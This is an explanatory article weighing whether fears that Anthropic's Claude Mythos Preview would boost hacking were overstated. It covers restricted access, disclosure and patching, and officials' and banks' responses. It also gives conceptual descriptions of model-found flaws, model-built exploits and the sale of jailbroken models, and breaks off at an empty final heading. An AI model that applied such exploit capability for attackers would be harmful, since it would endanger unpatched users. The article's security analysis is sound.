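# Were fears of hacking with Claude Mythos overstated?

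## What Reuters reported in May 2026

On 20 May 2026, the news agency Reuters published *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*. The American company Anthropic had announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks earlier and warned about what such software could do to computer security. Officials in several countries had met banks to assess the danger, and the White House was weighing rules on how companies release new models. The reporter, AJ Vicens, gathered the views of people who work in cybersecurity and found some of them much calmer than the policymakers. The article opened with the judgement that early fears of a dramatic boost to hacking were "looking overstated". That judgement is now more than six months old, and many later events bear on it.

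### The launch of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and code and follows instructions in ordinary language. Anthropic built it for general use and did not train it specially for hacking. Its skill at attacking software came with broader gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post that Anthropic's staff published on launch day.

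A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It added that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It gave three examples that had already been patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A flaw in the video software FFmpeg had lasted 16 years in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain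 full control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

Carlini and colleagues reported that even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got a complete working exploit from the model overnight, after asking it to find a flaw that would let them run code on someone else's computer.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, which anyone can use later to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The count of "thousands" was also partly a projection. Contractors had manually reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. In estimating the total, Anthropic assumed the rest would hold up about as well.

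Anthropic's main warning was that it expected such abilities to spread before long to people with no commitment to using them safely. It thought the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Its staff believed that defenders would eventually have the advantage, after a transition that might be tumultuous. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained in May that the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join those into a complete attack had concerned staff most in testing, more than its ability to find flaws.

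### Who got the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

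Partners could scan their own products and open-source code (which anyone may read and reuse), probe finished programs without seeing the source, and stage trial break-ins. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to publish the lessons within 90 days.

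On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, with power, water, healthcare and communications better represented than before. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* put the new total at about 200 and cited a Financial Times report that the new organisations included Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. A minister confirmed in BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* that Canada's government had access through its national cybersecurity agency.

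On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a successor, Claude Mythos 5, over national security risks. By 27 June it had approved the model for more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which covers the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The Glasswing members are moving into one of those tiers.

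When Reuters published its report, only about 50 organisations had official access to Mythos Preview. A quiet month under those conditions was weak evidence about what would happen once many people had a Mythos-class model, meaning any model about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic could choose its own customers but not other companies' customers, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model.

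### The life of a flaw

Suppose a small company sells a booking program to 500 clinics. A patient logs in, opens an appointment and sees its number in the web address. The program checks that the patient has logged in but not that the appointment is theirs, so the patient can read a stranger's medical record by changing the number. This vulnerability may go unnoticed for years.

Eventually somebody finds the flaw, perhaps a security researcher using an AI model to read the code. At this point it is only a suspicion, because models and people both produce false positives, or reports of flaws that don't exist. So the researcher validates the finding by setting up two test accounts and trying the trick. She also judges how much harm it could do and how soon the company should fix it. This checking and ranking is called triage.

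She then reports the flaw privately to the company. According to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry's convention is to make a flaw public 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch becomes available before then, about 45 days after the patch. A disclosed flaw usually carries a CVE, a standard public identifier for that flaw.

Meanwhile the company writes a patch that adds the missing check, tests that it does not break the booking calendar, and releases it. Each of the 500 clinics stays vulnerable until it installs the patch, and some will take months. Remediation means all of this work, from writing the patch to getting it installed.

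A thief can attack at almost any stage by writing a short script, called an exploit, that runs through every appointment number and copies the records. The flaw is a zero-day if he uses the script before the flaw is public, and an N-day if he waits for the announcement and attacks clinics that have not updated. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days in some ways more dangerous, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is. They also use "zero-day" more broadly, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. The thousands of zero-days in Anthropic's launch announcement were flaws that had been discovered, but not necessarily used in attacks. Once there is evidence of real attacks, the US cybersecurity agency CISA may add a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). The security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue.

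A model that finds flaws faster speeds up the first step for both researchers and thieves, but by itself it doesn't help the clinics.

### Four claims

Reuters' case for calm came down to four claims.

1. Comparable abilities already existed. A person with extensive experience of vulnerability research and early access to Mythos, whom Reuters did not name, said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years".
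2. The ability will not translate directly into attacks. Isaac Evans, founder and chief executive of the software security firm Semgrep, said the official response went beyond what anyone knows about how the model's abilities carry over to the field, and Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official now at the security firm Halcyon, said that most threats still do not rely on AI at all.
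3. Validating and fixing flaws is harder than finding them. The same unnamed researcher said that organisations are generally not ready to process a flood of new findings, or to fix them without breaking their systems.
4. Computing power and harnesses limit use for now. Anthony Grieco, chief security and trust officer at Cisco, said that getting the most out of Mythos takes both adequate computing and a rigorous harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits, and runs it on a task), and Nick Adam of the financial-services company State Street called this a barrier to entry.

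The same article also gives many reasons to doubt them. Evans called the model "a real technical advance". The unnamed researcher said that it finds more than its predecessors with less detailed instructions, and so lowers the skill a user needs. Grieco said that it scans code much faster and helps experienced staff cut false positives, and Reuters added that it had fewer guardrails than earlier models. Nine days earlier, Google had announced that it had caught a major criminal group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a mass scale. Adam expected someone to solve the problem of computing and harnesses "pretty quickly".

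The claim that organisations cannot repair flaws as fast as models find them is an odd argument for calm, because if it is true, the clinics in the example stay open to the thief for longer. Anthropic, which had raised the alarm, took the same view two days later. Its 22 May update said that the limit on progress had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The two sides agree on these facts but disagree about whether they are reassuring.

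The researcher's claim that comparable abilities already existed also needs qualifying, because it was about finding bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company in the Glasswing programme, ran other leading models in the same harness as Mythos, and they found a fair number of the same underlying bugs. However, they tended not to combine those bugs into a working attack. The researcher could therefore be right about bugs without addressing Anthropic's main worry, which was exploits.

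### The people Reuters quoted

The argument relies on five people. A White House official and an Anthropic spokesperson also appear, but they spoke about the government's dealings with AI companies. One of the five is anonymous and supplied two of the four claims. Grieco's employer was a Glasswing launch partner. Semgrep sells tools that scan code for flaws, and Halcyon sells protection against ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Adam, the only named speaker from outside the technology and security trades, spoke on a panel at Vanderbilt University. All five are well informed, but five people's views are weak evidence of what the cybersecurity world thinks.

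It would be hasty to dismiss them as interested parties, though, because security firms tend to profit from alarm, and their interests should have pushed them towards exaggerating the threat. Semgrep used its message to customers about Mythos to promote one of its own products. Cisco's *Glasswing* advertised a broadcast on 28 May with the line that viewers had so far seen the tip of the Mythos iceberg.

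A month before the Reuters article, in Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), Evans had described the model as a significant advance in a trend that favours attackers. Unlike the unnamed researcher, he thought existing models could not easily replicate it, and he was glad that Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access. Much of the post rebuts people who had dismissed Mythos. His complaint to Reuters was about policymakers' response, which he could consistently consider excessive while thinking the model important.

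None of the three is simply a sceptic. Grieco had written on Cisco's blog in April that AI lowers the threshold for attackers and lets less-skilled ones launch complex, high-impact campaigns. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that Kaiser told the RSAC 2026 security conference that AI would help amateur criminals much more than sophisticated ones in the near future. She also warned at another conference, Infosecurity Europe, that ransomware was evolving with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026).

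The headline is also stronger than the article. It describes fears of "unfettered hacking" as "overstated", but in the article they are "looking overstated", only "some" practitioners consider the broader response overblown, and access to a model like Mythos will not "immediately" enable operations that were previously out of reach for bad actors. The Australian outlet iTnews ran the story under a softer headline, *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model likely 'overstated'*.

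The word "immediately" is important because Anthropic's fear was about what would follow once such models spread. Reuters itself expected the barriers to fall but gave no date. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

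## The case for alarm

Anthropic did not predict a wave of attacks in the spring of 2026. It warned of a dangerous interval, which would begin when people willing to misuse models like Mythos Preview got hold of them, and end once developers had made important software much harder to attack. Put together, its launch announcement of 7 April and its update of 22 May make this argument:

1. Models greatly reduce the time, money and skill needed to find and exploit flaws.
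2. Patches reach users slowly.
3. Other developers will soon have equally capable models, and no company has safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse.
4. So for a while, attacks will be cheaper and easier than before, against software that still has many unrepaired flaws.

Carlini and colleagues reported what the first step cost them. Their search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs of the model, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. One exploit that gave full control of a Linux machine took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. It started from already public flaws, and they noted that such work had historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. Those sums might make an amateur hesitate but would not deter a ransomware gang or a government.

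The clinics with the booking program illustrate the second step. More discoveries could make their position worse for a time, because each patch also creates an N-day, a publicly known flaw that attackers can exploit on systems that haven't installed the patch. Some maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

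Others shared Anthropic's expectation that rivals would catch up. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a report on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that comparable models were probably not far behind. Later in the year, SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* named GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as narrowing the gap. Anthropic wrote in May that if a company released a similarly capable model without safeguards, exploiting flawed software would become "dramatically cheaper and easier for almost anyone in the world".

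The argument is weakest on what attackers would do. It gives good reasons to expect cheaper attacks, but does not show how many criminals would change their methods or how much extra damage they would do. If stolen passwords already get them into most of the systems they target, cheaper exploits may add little.

Anthropic expects models to become a standard part of defence, because developers can use them to remove flaws before they release their code. Carlini and colleagues compared models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now use them routinely. Anthropic was worried about timing, and said at the launch that defending the world's software might take years, while models were likely to advance substantially within months.

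### One flaw in wolfSSL

When a device connects to a bank, the bank's server identifies itself with a digital certificate signed by a trusted authority. The device checks the signature before it trusts the server. Many products make this check with wolfSSL, a free code library that developers build into their software. Anthropic says billions of devices use wolfSSL.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in the check (the flaw is now called CVE-2026-5194) and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates. The attacker could then run a fake website for a bank or an email provider that would look legitimate to visitors. heise online's *Security vulnerability* explained that he would still have to lure people to his server. He would not need to break into the bank or anyone's device, though. One such finding can matter a lot because a mistake in a shared library weakens many products,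 even when their makers did nothing wrong.

WolfSSL rated the flaw critical and fixed it in one day. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list for security announcements, gave 8 April as the release date of the patched version. But the patch did not reach all users at once. Debian's *CVE-2026-5194* shows that Debian, a widely used Linux operating system, included the patched version in the editions still in development while three released editions remained vulnerable.

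Debian's staff had also marked the flaw as a minor issue. Only copies of wolfSSL built with a particular combination of signature methods needed the fix urgently, so the figure of billions of devices shows how widely the library is used, not how many people were in danger. The example is better evidence for Anthropic's point about slow patching than for the most frightening reading of the flaw.

### What officials and banks did

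On 7 April, the day of the launch, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to an urgent meeting at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators class all these banks as systemically important, which means the stability of the global financial system depends partly on theirs. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was for the system as a whole.

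Many of the bankers were already in Washington, so the meeting was a little less dramatic than it sounds. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said its purpose was to make sure the bankers knew about the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Three days later, the Bank of Canada met with Canada's major banks on the same subject.

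Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech on 14 April that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). It was the most quoted remark of the month, though it was often quoted without the "may". At Bailey's request, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for dangers to the financial system (CMS, *AI and Cyber Risk*, 2026).

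But on 22 April a group convened by Bailey's own bank concluded that the country's financial industry was "prepared", Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported. On 15 May the FCA (which regulates financial firms), the Bank of England and the Treasury jointly said that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and worked faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They told firms to prepare to fix more flaws more quickly, monitor the software they buy from others and replace systems that no longer get updates. But they presented this as a reminder of existing expectations and added no new ones.

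In Washington, officials argued for weeks about whether to control the release of new models. Some wanted mandatory vetting, and Hassett compared the review he had in mind to the approval of new drugs, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. The order drafted for President Trump was much milder and would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. The White House called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned that morning to relay the industry's fear that voluntary review would become licensing. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according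 to Fortune (2026).

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that cut the 90 days to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. It also instructed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches. Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, so it was evidently willing to go beyond voluntary review.

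By May, a handful of the largest American banks had the model and had started testing their own systems with it. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) described what they found. Most of the flaws were minor, and one person with knowledge of the findings said several hundred to thousands were ranked low to moderate. But the banks worried that they could no longer leave small flaws for later, because the model was expert at combining several into a serious one. In some cases they patched flaws in days that might once have waited weeks. They also hurried to replace ageing technology and shared what they learned with smaller banks that didn't have access.

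Some of these reactions are better evidence than others that the danger was real. The meeting on 7 April took place before outsiders could check much, so it mainly shows that senior officials found Anthropic's warning credible. The banks' work is stronger evidence, because they ran the model on their own systems and then spent money responding to what it found. A senior bank regulator told Reuters that Mythos had been as powerful as anticipated.

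### Security professionals who agreed

Some of the best support came from people who had no stake in Mythos. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, tracked down the patch for the OpenBSD flaw on launch day. It was dated 25 March, and the surrounding code was indeed about 27 years old. "There's enough smoke here that I believe there's a fire," he concluded in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

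He also quoted two maintainers who had noticed a change before the launch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the core of Linux, said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously bad but had become real and good about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on these reports. Both men were describing reports made with earlier models, so their evidence supports the trend Anthropic described but not its claims about Mythos in particular.

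James Shank, director of threat operations at the security firm Expel, told IT Brew's *You said you're concerned about Mythos* that models change how fast people can develop exploits and how much it costs to discover flaws. His concern was whether defenders could respond in time. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, said that skilled people could already get what Mythos does from other models. This is close to the first of the four claims for calm, but he concluded that the skill would become automated and that many more people would then have it.

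Mogull helped write a briefing for security chiefs, *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, which his organisation published in April with the SANS Institute, a training company. Its lead author, Gadi Evron, said the team had built it in three days because security chiefs needed it immediately, and called Mythos "the first wave". More than 60 people contributed and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it, according to Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*. Many of them are independent of Anthropic but work for firms that sell protection against hacking and can profit from alarm.

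One contributor, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that Anthropic had published how often contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how many false alarms its unfiltered output contained. Without that number, nobody could tell whether the showcased examples were typical. Anthropic partly answered this in May by reporting that about 91% of the 1,752 serious findings reviewed so far were real. Schneier evidently thought that organisations should prepare even though Anthropic had not proved its case.

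### Anthropic's interest in the alarm

Calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", as Willison put it. Anthropic had plenty to gain, because it charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its best widely available model, and the alarm gave large companies a reason to want it. Mike Krieger, one of Anthropic's leaders, told Reuters that the price should be low enough to encourage use and high enough to be "funding the business". Anthropic was also offering Claude Security, a code-scanning tool, to organisations that could not get Mythos. Limiting access to Mythos meant forgoing general sales for a while, but scarcity can also help to market a product.

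However, Anthropic's commercial motive does not make its warnings false. The motive is a good reason to give little weight to the company's unsupported word, especially its predictions. But the patch that Willison found in OpenBSD and wolfSSL's decision to rate its own flaw critical do not depend on Anthropic's word. The officials also had no obvious reason to help with Anthropic's marketing, since the Trump administration was fighting the company in court at the time.

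Anthropic's motive matters most in its choice of which examples to show. Every example at the launch could be real and still mislead if the company picked the most impressive ones. Schneier's question about false alarms was more useful than speculation about the company's sincerity because data could answer it.

### When precaution is reasonable

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance this year of a break-in that would cost it $200 million, and can reduce the chance to 3% by spending $2 million on faster patching. The spending prevents $4 million in losses on average, so the bank should do it. But the bank had a 95% chance of avoiding a break-in anyway, so the money will probably look wasted, even though a year without a break-in doesn't show that spending it was a mistake.

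Carlini and colleagues had such precedents in mind. In 2006 the US government's standards agency began a competition for a successor to SHA-2, a method of computing the hashes that much of computer security depends on, although nobody had broken it then or has since. *The AI Vulnerability Storm* ends with a comparison to the millennium bug, a date-handling flaw that people feared would make computers misread the year 2000 and that engineers spent years working to prevent. Joyce Cyber's *Getting "Mythos Ready" with your Defenses* endorsed the comparison. The comparison is awkward because when a feared disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the preparations worked or the fear was excessive.

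This reasoning could justify almost any alarm if nobody considered the burden of the precautions. A precaution is disproportionate when its burden outweighs the harm it can be expected to prevent, or when a less burdensome one would work nearly as well. Most of what Anthropic and the British authorities recommended is clearly proportionate, because installing patches sooner, requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good logs also help against ordinary criminals. But Reuters' sources thought faster patching might require banks to take systems offline more often, and frequent outages to fix trivial flaws would harm the customers the patches were meant to protect.

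Release rules are harder to judge. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, conceded that 90 days was a significant delay in a fast-moving race, and doubted whether the government had the staff to review every model in time. They still thought the delay was worth accepting, because without settled rules a serious attack would probably lead to hasty, indiscriminate ones. A mandatory system would need stronger evidence than a voluntary one, since companies could not opt out if it worked badly.

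Restricting access also limits defenders. On 29 May, Bailey said that British banks still could not use Mythos to check their own systems, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. Keeping the model from them would become harder to justify as other companies' models caught up, because attackers could then use something comparable.

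## The case that the fears were overstated

People who called the fears about Mythos overstated meant different things. Some thought the model was not much better than models already on the market. Some accepted that it was better but expected it to change real attacks very little. Others thought the danger was real but misunderstood, because fixing flaws is harder than finding them. These claims need different evidence, and a person can hold one while rejecting another. Several of the best-known critics are quite worried about AI and hacking.

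### Other models could do much the same

Bruce Schneier was the most prominent person to make this case. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026), published in May, he argued that many models had become good at finding flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable to Mythos, and the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. He suspected that Anthropic was presenting its limited release as a virtue when it was a necessity, because Mythos was expensive to run and the company seemed to lack the resources for a general release. In June he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws was "just not true".

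But Schneier also wrote in May that "the truth is scary", and he expected a deluge of attackers using newly found flaws, many of them in systems that can't or won't be patched. His argument is a reason to doubt Anthropic's marketing, but if anything it is also a reason to worry more about hacking, because if other models are as good as Mythos, keeping Mythos from the public protects people less than Anthropic hoped.

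The security blog flyingpenguin was far more dismissive. The best point in its post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* concerned a test on the browser Firefox. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 kinds of crash in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each, and the model produced a full exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72.4%. But almost all of these exploits relied on the same two flaws, so they were not 181 separate ways into Firefox. Without those two flaws, the rate fell to 4.4%. An older model had found the crashes, Mozilla had already patched the two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. All these details came from Anthropic's own technical documentation.

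Mythos was still better than its predecessors. According to Carlini and colleagues, the earlier model Opus 4.6 had the same two flaws available but produced an exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. An attacker needs only one working exploit, so being able to exploit the two easiest flaws is a real gain. The blog's author told a reader that he had never denied Mythos had improvements. His complaint was that they fell far short of making the model too dangerous to release.

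Niels Provos, who wrote the OpenBSD code that contained the 27-year-old flaw, told Wilson in *Mythos smythos! How to find 0day with lesser models* that he later found zero-days with older models. His results support Schneier's claim about finding flaws, but not the broader claim that Mythos was ordinary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

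### Attackers hardly needed it

Isaac Evans of Semgrep told Reuters that there was "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". A minister who hears that a model can break into every major operating system still doesn't know how many more break-ins will follow, which is what a practitioner wants to know. In May nobody had the data to answer that question. Anthropic's own tests gave some reason for caution about predicting an increase. According to the passages that flyingpenguin quoted, the model could carry out complete attacks on small simulated networks, but those networks had weak security and no active defences.

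A lack of evidence is a poor reason for either calm or alarm, and Evans doesn't seem to have been calm. In his April post for Semgrep, he noted that Google's launch of a large free fuzzing service had not led the Fed chairman to call an emergency meeting of banks, and added "maybe it should have!"

Cynthia Kaiser told Reuters that criminals had become very good at ransomware without AI, and that attacks were already happening in under an hour. If so, a faster tool adds little, because most victims can't respond within an hour.

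Kaiser's figure is sound, but it describes the fast end of the range. CyberScoop reported research by her firm, Halcyon, which found that the Akira gang could go from first access to full encryption in under an hour. At Infosecurity Europe, according to Computer Weekly, Kaiser put a typical cyberattack at four hours. The bigger difficulty is that the hour covers only the time after the criminals break in. It leaves out how long they spent looking for a way in and how many other companies they tried and failed to enter. Exploits that are easier to produce would help them at that stage. Halcyon later found that another gang, DragonForce, also finished in under an hour, and SecurityBrief reported that the gang got in by exploiting flaws in edge infrastructure, the equipment that sits between a company's network and the internet.

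Marcus Hutchins gave the fullest version of the argument. He became famous in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak, and now researches threats at the security firm Expel. In a discussion that Expel published in May, *Claude Mythos and AI exploit development* (Garrison, 2026), he reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Criminals mostly get in by tricking people into giving up passwords or clicking on malicious links. From Expel's logs, he guessed that such methods made up about 99% of attacks.
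2. Even before AI, skilled developers could often turn a patch into a useful exploit within a day. They sold most of their work to governments, and criminals never took much interest.
3. So cheaper exploits will not change what criminals do until they have an economic reason to switch, which he did not expect soon.

He did expect some change among poorer governments that could not previously afford zero-days. He also thought defenders could catch many attacks without knowing the flaw in advance, because exploits tend to make a computer behave very oddly.

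The 99% was an offhand estimate from one company's customers, and Hutchins said he had not tried Mythos. He had tested other models by posing as a novice, and he told Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, that the malware they produced usually didn't work. This is useful evidence about novices using the models of early 2026, but it concerns malware, not exploits.

Expel's technology chief, Greg Notch, disagreed with Hutchins in the same discussion. He granted that criminals still preferred passwords because they were easier to get. But he thought Hutchins was picturing the same attackers as before, when less skilled people were about to gain new abilities. He added that attackers used exploits much more before companies moved their work to cloud services, and could return to them if the costs changed. I think this is the weak point in Hutchins's case, because criminals prefer passwords for being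 cheaper than exploits, and Mythos-class models make exploits cheaper.

TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* called the model "legitimately impressive" but said most defenders did not need to drop everything because of it. A researcher told Computer Weekly that most of the coding in cybercrime is the same routine work any small startup does, and that criminals were using AI mostly for that.

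### Defenders have more money

Hutchins also argued that the richest users of AI are defenders. In remarks carried by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, he said they can use models costing billions of dollars to examine their software, and that criminals cannot come close to that funding. His colleague James Shank added in the Expel discussion that defenders start with full knowledge of their own systems, which attackers have to discover. If both sides have similar tools, the side with more computing power and better information should find the flaws first.

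This is persuasive for a company like Microsoft, which can search its own code and issue a patch. It is much less so for the clinics with the booking program, which lack the money and the source code and must wait for someone else's patch. Shank himself conceded in *Anthropic Mythos didn't break your security. It found what was already broken* (Baker and Shank, 2026) that owners of closed-source software had a real advantage over attackers but most were not using it.

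Criminals also don't need to build a model to use one. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that by July, underground markets were selling AI-powered hacking services and jailbroken models (ones stripped of their safeguards). Hutchins did not extend his argument to governments, which he thought could afford capable models of their own and probably had them.

Evans said in April that nobody yet knew whether different models and methods tend to find the same flaws. If they do, a defender who searches first can remove most of what an attacker would find. Otherwise, the defender can spend heavily and still miss the flaw that the attacker uses.

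### What $20,000 bought in OpenBSD

Hutchins's best-known example was the OpenBSD flaw. On 11 April he wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find it. OpenBSD had only 0.1% of the market and paid no rewards for reporting flaws, so few researchers had a reason to look. On this view, the flaw survived for 27 years because of neglect, so finding it proved little. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, summed up the argument by saying that $20,000 was a lot for a single bug.

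The flaw is in the code that tracks which data has arrived at the other end of a connection, where OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. An attacker can send an acknowledgement with a number so far out of range that the arithmetic wraps round and the number counts as both too low and too high. OpenBSD then deletes the only entry in the list, tries to attach a new entry to the one it has just deleted, and crashes.

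Anthropic's account supports the age of the flaw and the rough cost, but that money paid for more than one finding. The same thousand runs turned up several dozen more. If there were 36 others, each finding cost about $540. Carlini and colleagues described this flaw as the most critical, so the others were presumably worth less, and the price does not include the time people spent checking the findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this number means little because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

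The flaw's practical value is harder to settle. Ta Nea reported Hutchins as saying that Anthropic had admitted the flaw was not exploitable. But Carlini and colleagues wrote that an attacker could use it to crash machines remotely and repeatedly, and might bring down corporate networks. They did say that another flaw, in FFmpeg, would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026) made Hutchins's point more carefully, saying that this type of error usually crashes a system without giving the attacker control of it. That criticism is fair, because a ransomware gang would have little use for a way to crash a rarely used operating system.

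Evans thought the price was close to what such a flaw would sell for, and expected models to get cheaper and human labour more expensive. Neglect also can't explain all of Anthropic's examples, because FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Hutchins was right that the OpenBSD flaw was a poor example of danger to ordinary companies, but $20,000 is a misleading measure of what it costs to find a bug with Mythos.

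### The trouble is in fixing

The unnamed researcher in the Reuters article regarded repair as the bigger challenge that models like Mythos had brought. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, also saw repair as the problem but was less worried. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities", he said in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Companies already had many known flaws that they did not fix, so he did not think finding more would change anything.

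Suppose a company has 1,000 known security flaws that it hasn't fixed, and a model finds 500 more. If attackers could already use any of the first 1,000, the extra 500 hardly matter, and Lindner is right. But perhaps attackers had ignored most of the 1,000 because writing exploits for them was too much work. A model that writes exploits with little effort would then make those flaws more dangerous, even if it never found a new one.

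Lindner also cited Anthropic's statement that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. In April this was mostly because the findings were recent. Anthropic had been collecting them for about a month and had people check the serious ones before reporting them. By June the low number of patches was harder to explain, and Schneier thought something was fishy about the data.

### Which claims fit together

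Someone can consistently believe that other models were about as good as Mythos and that repair is the real problem. The unnamed researcher seems to have believed something close to this. It is harder to believe that slow repair is a real danger while expecting attacks to barely change, because if nobody exploits the unrepaired flaws, the harm is limited to the work and disruption of fixing them.

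The claims also lead to different expectations for the rest of 2026:

| Claim | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other models were about as good | Teams with rival models find and exploit flaws about as well as teams with Mythos | Mythos keeps producing working exploits where its rivals fail |
| Attackers hardly needed it | Stolen passwords and phishing still start most break-ins | Exploits start a much larger share of break-ins |
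| The trouble is in fixing | Unrepaired flaws pile up, and attackers increasingly use flaws that already have patches | Organisations install patches about as fast as models find flaws |

### Who has changed their mind

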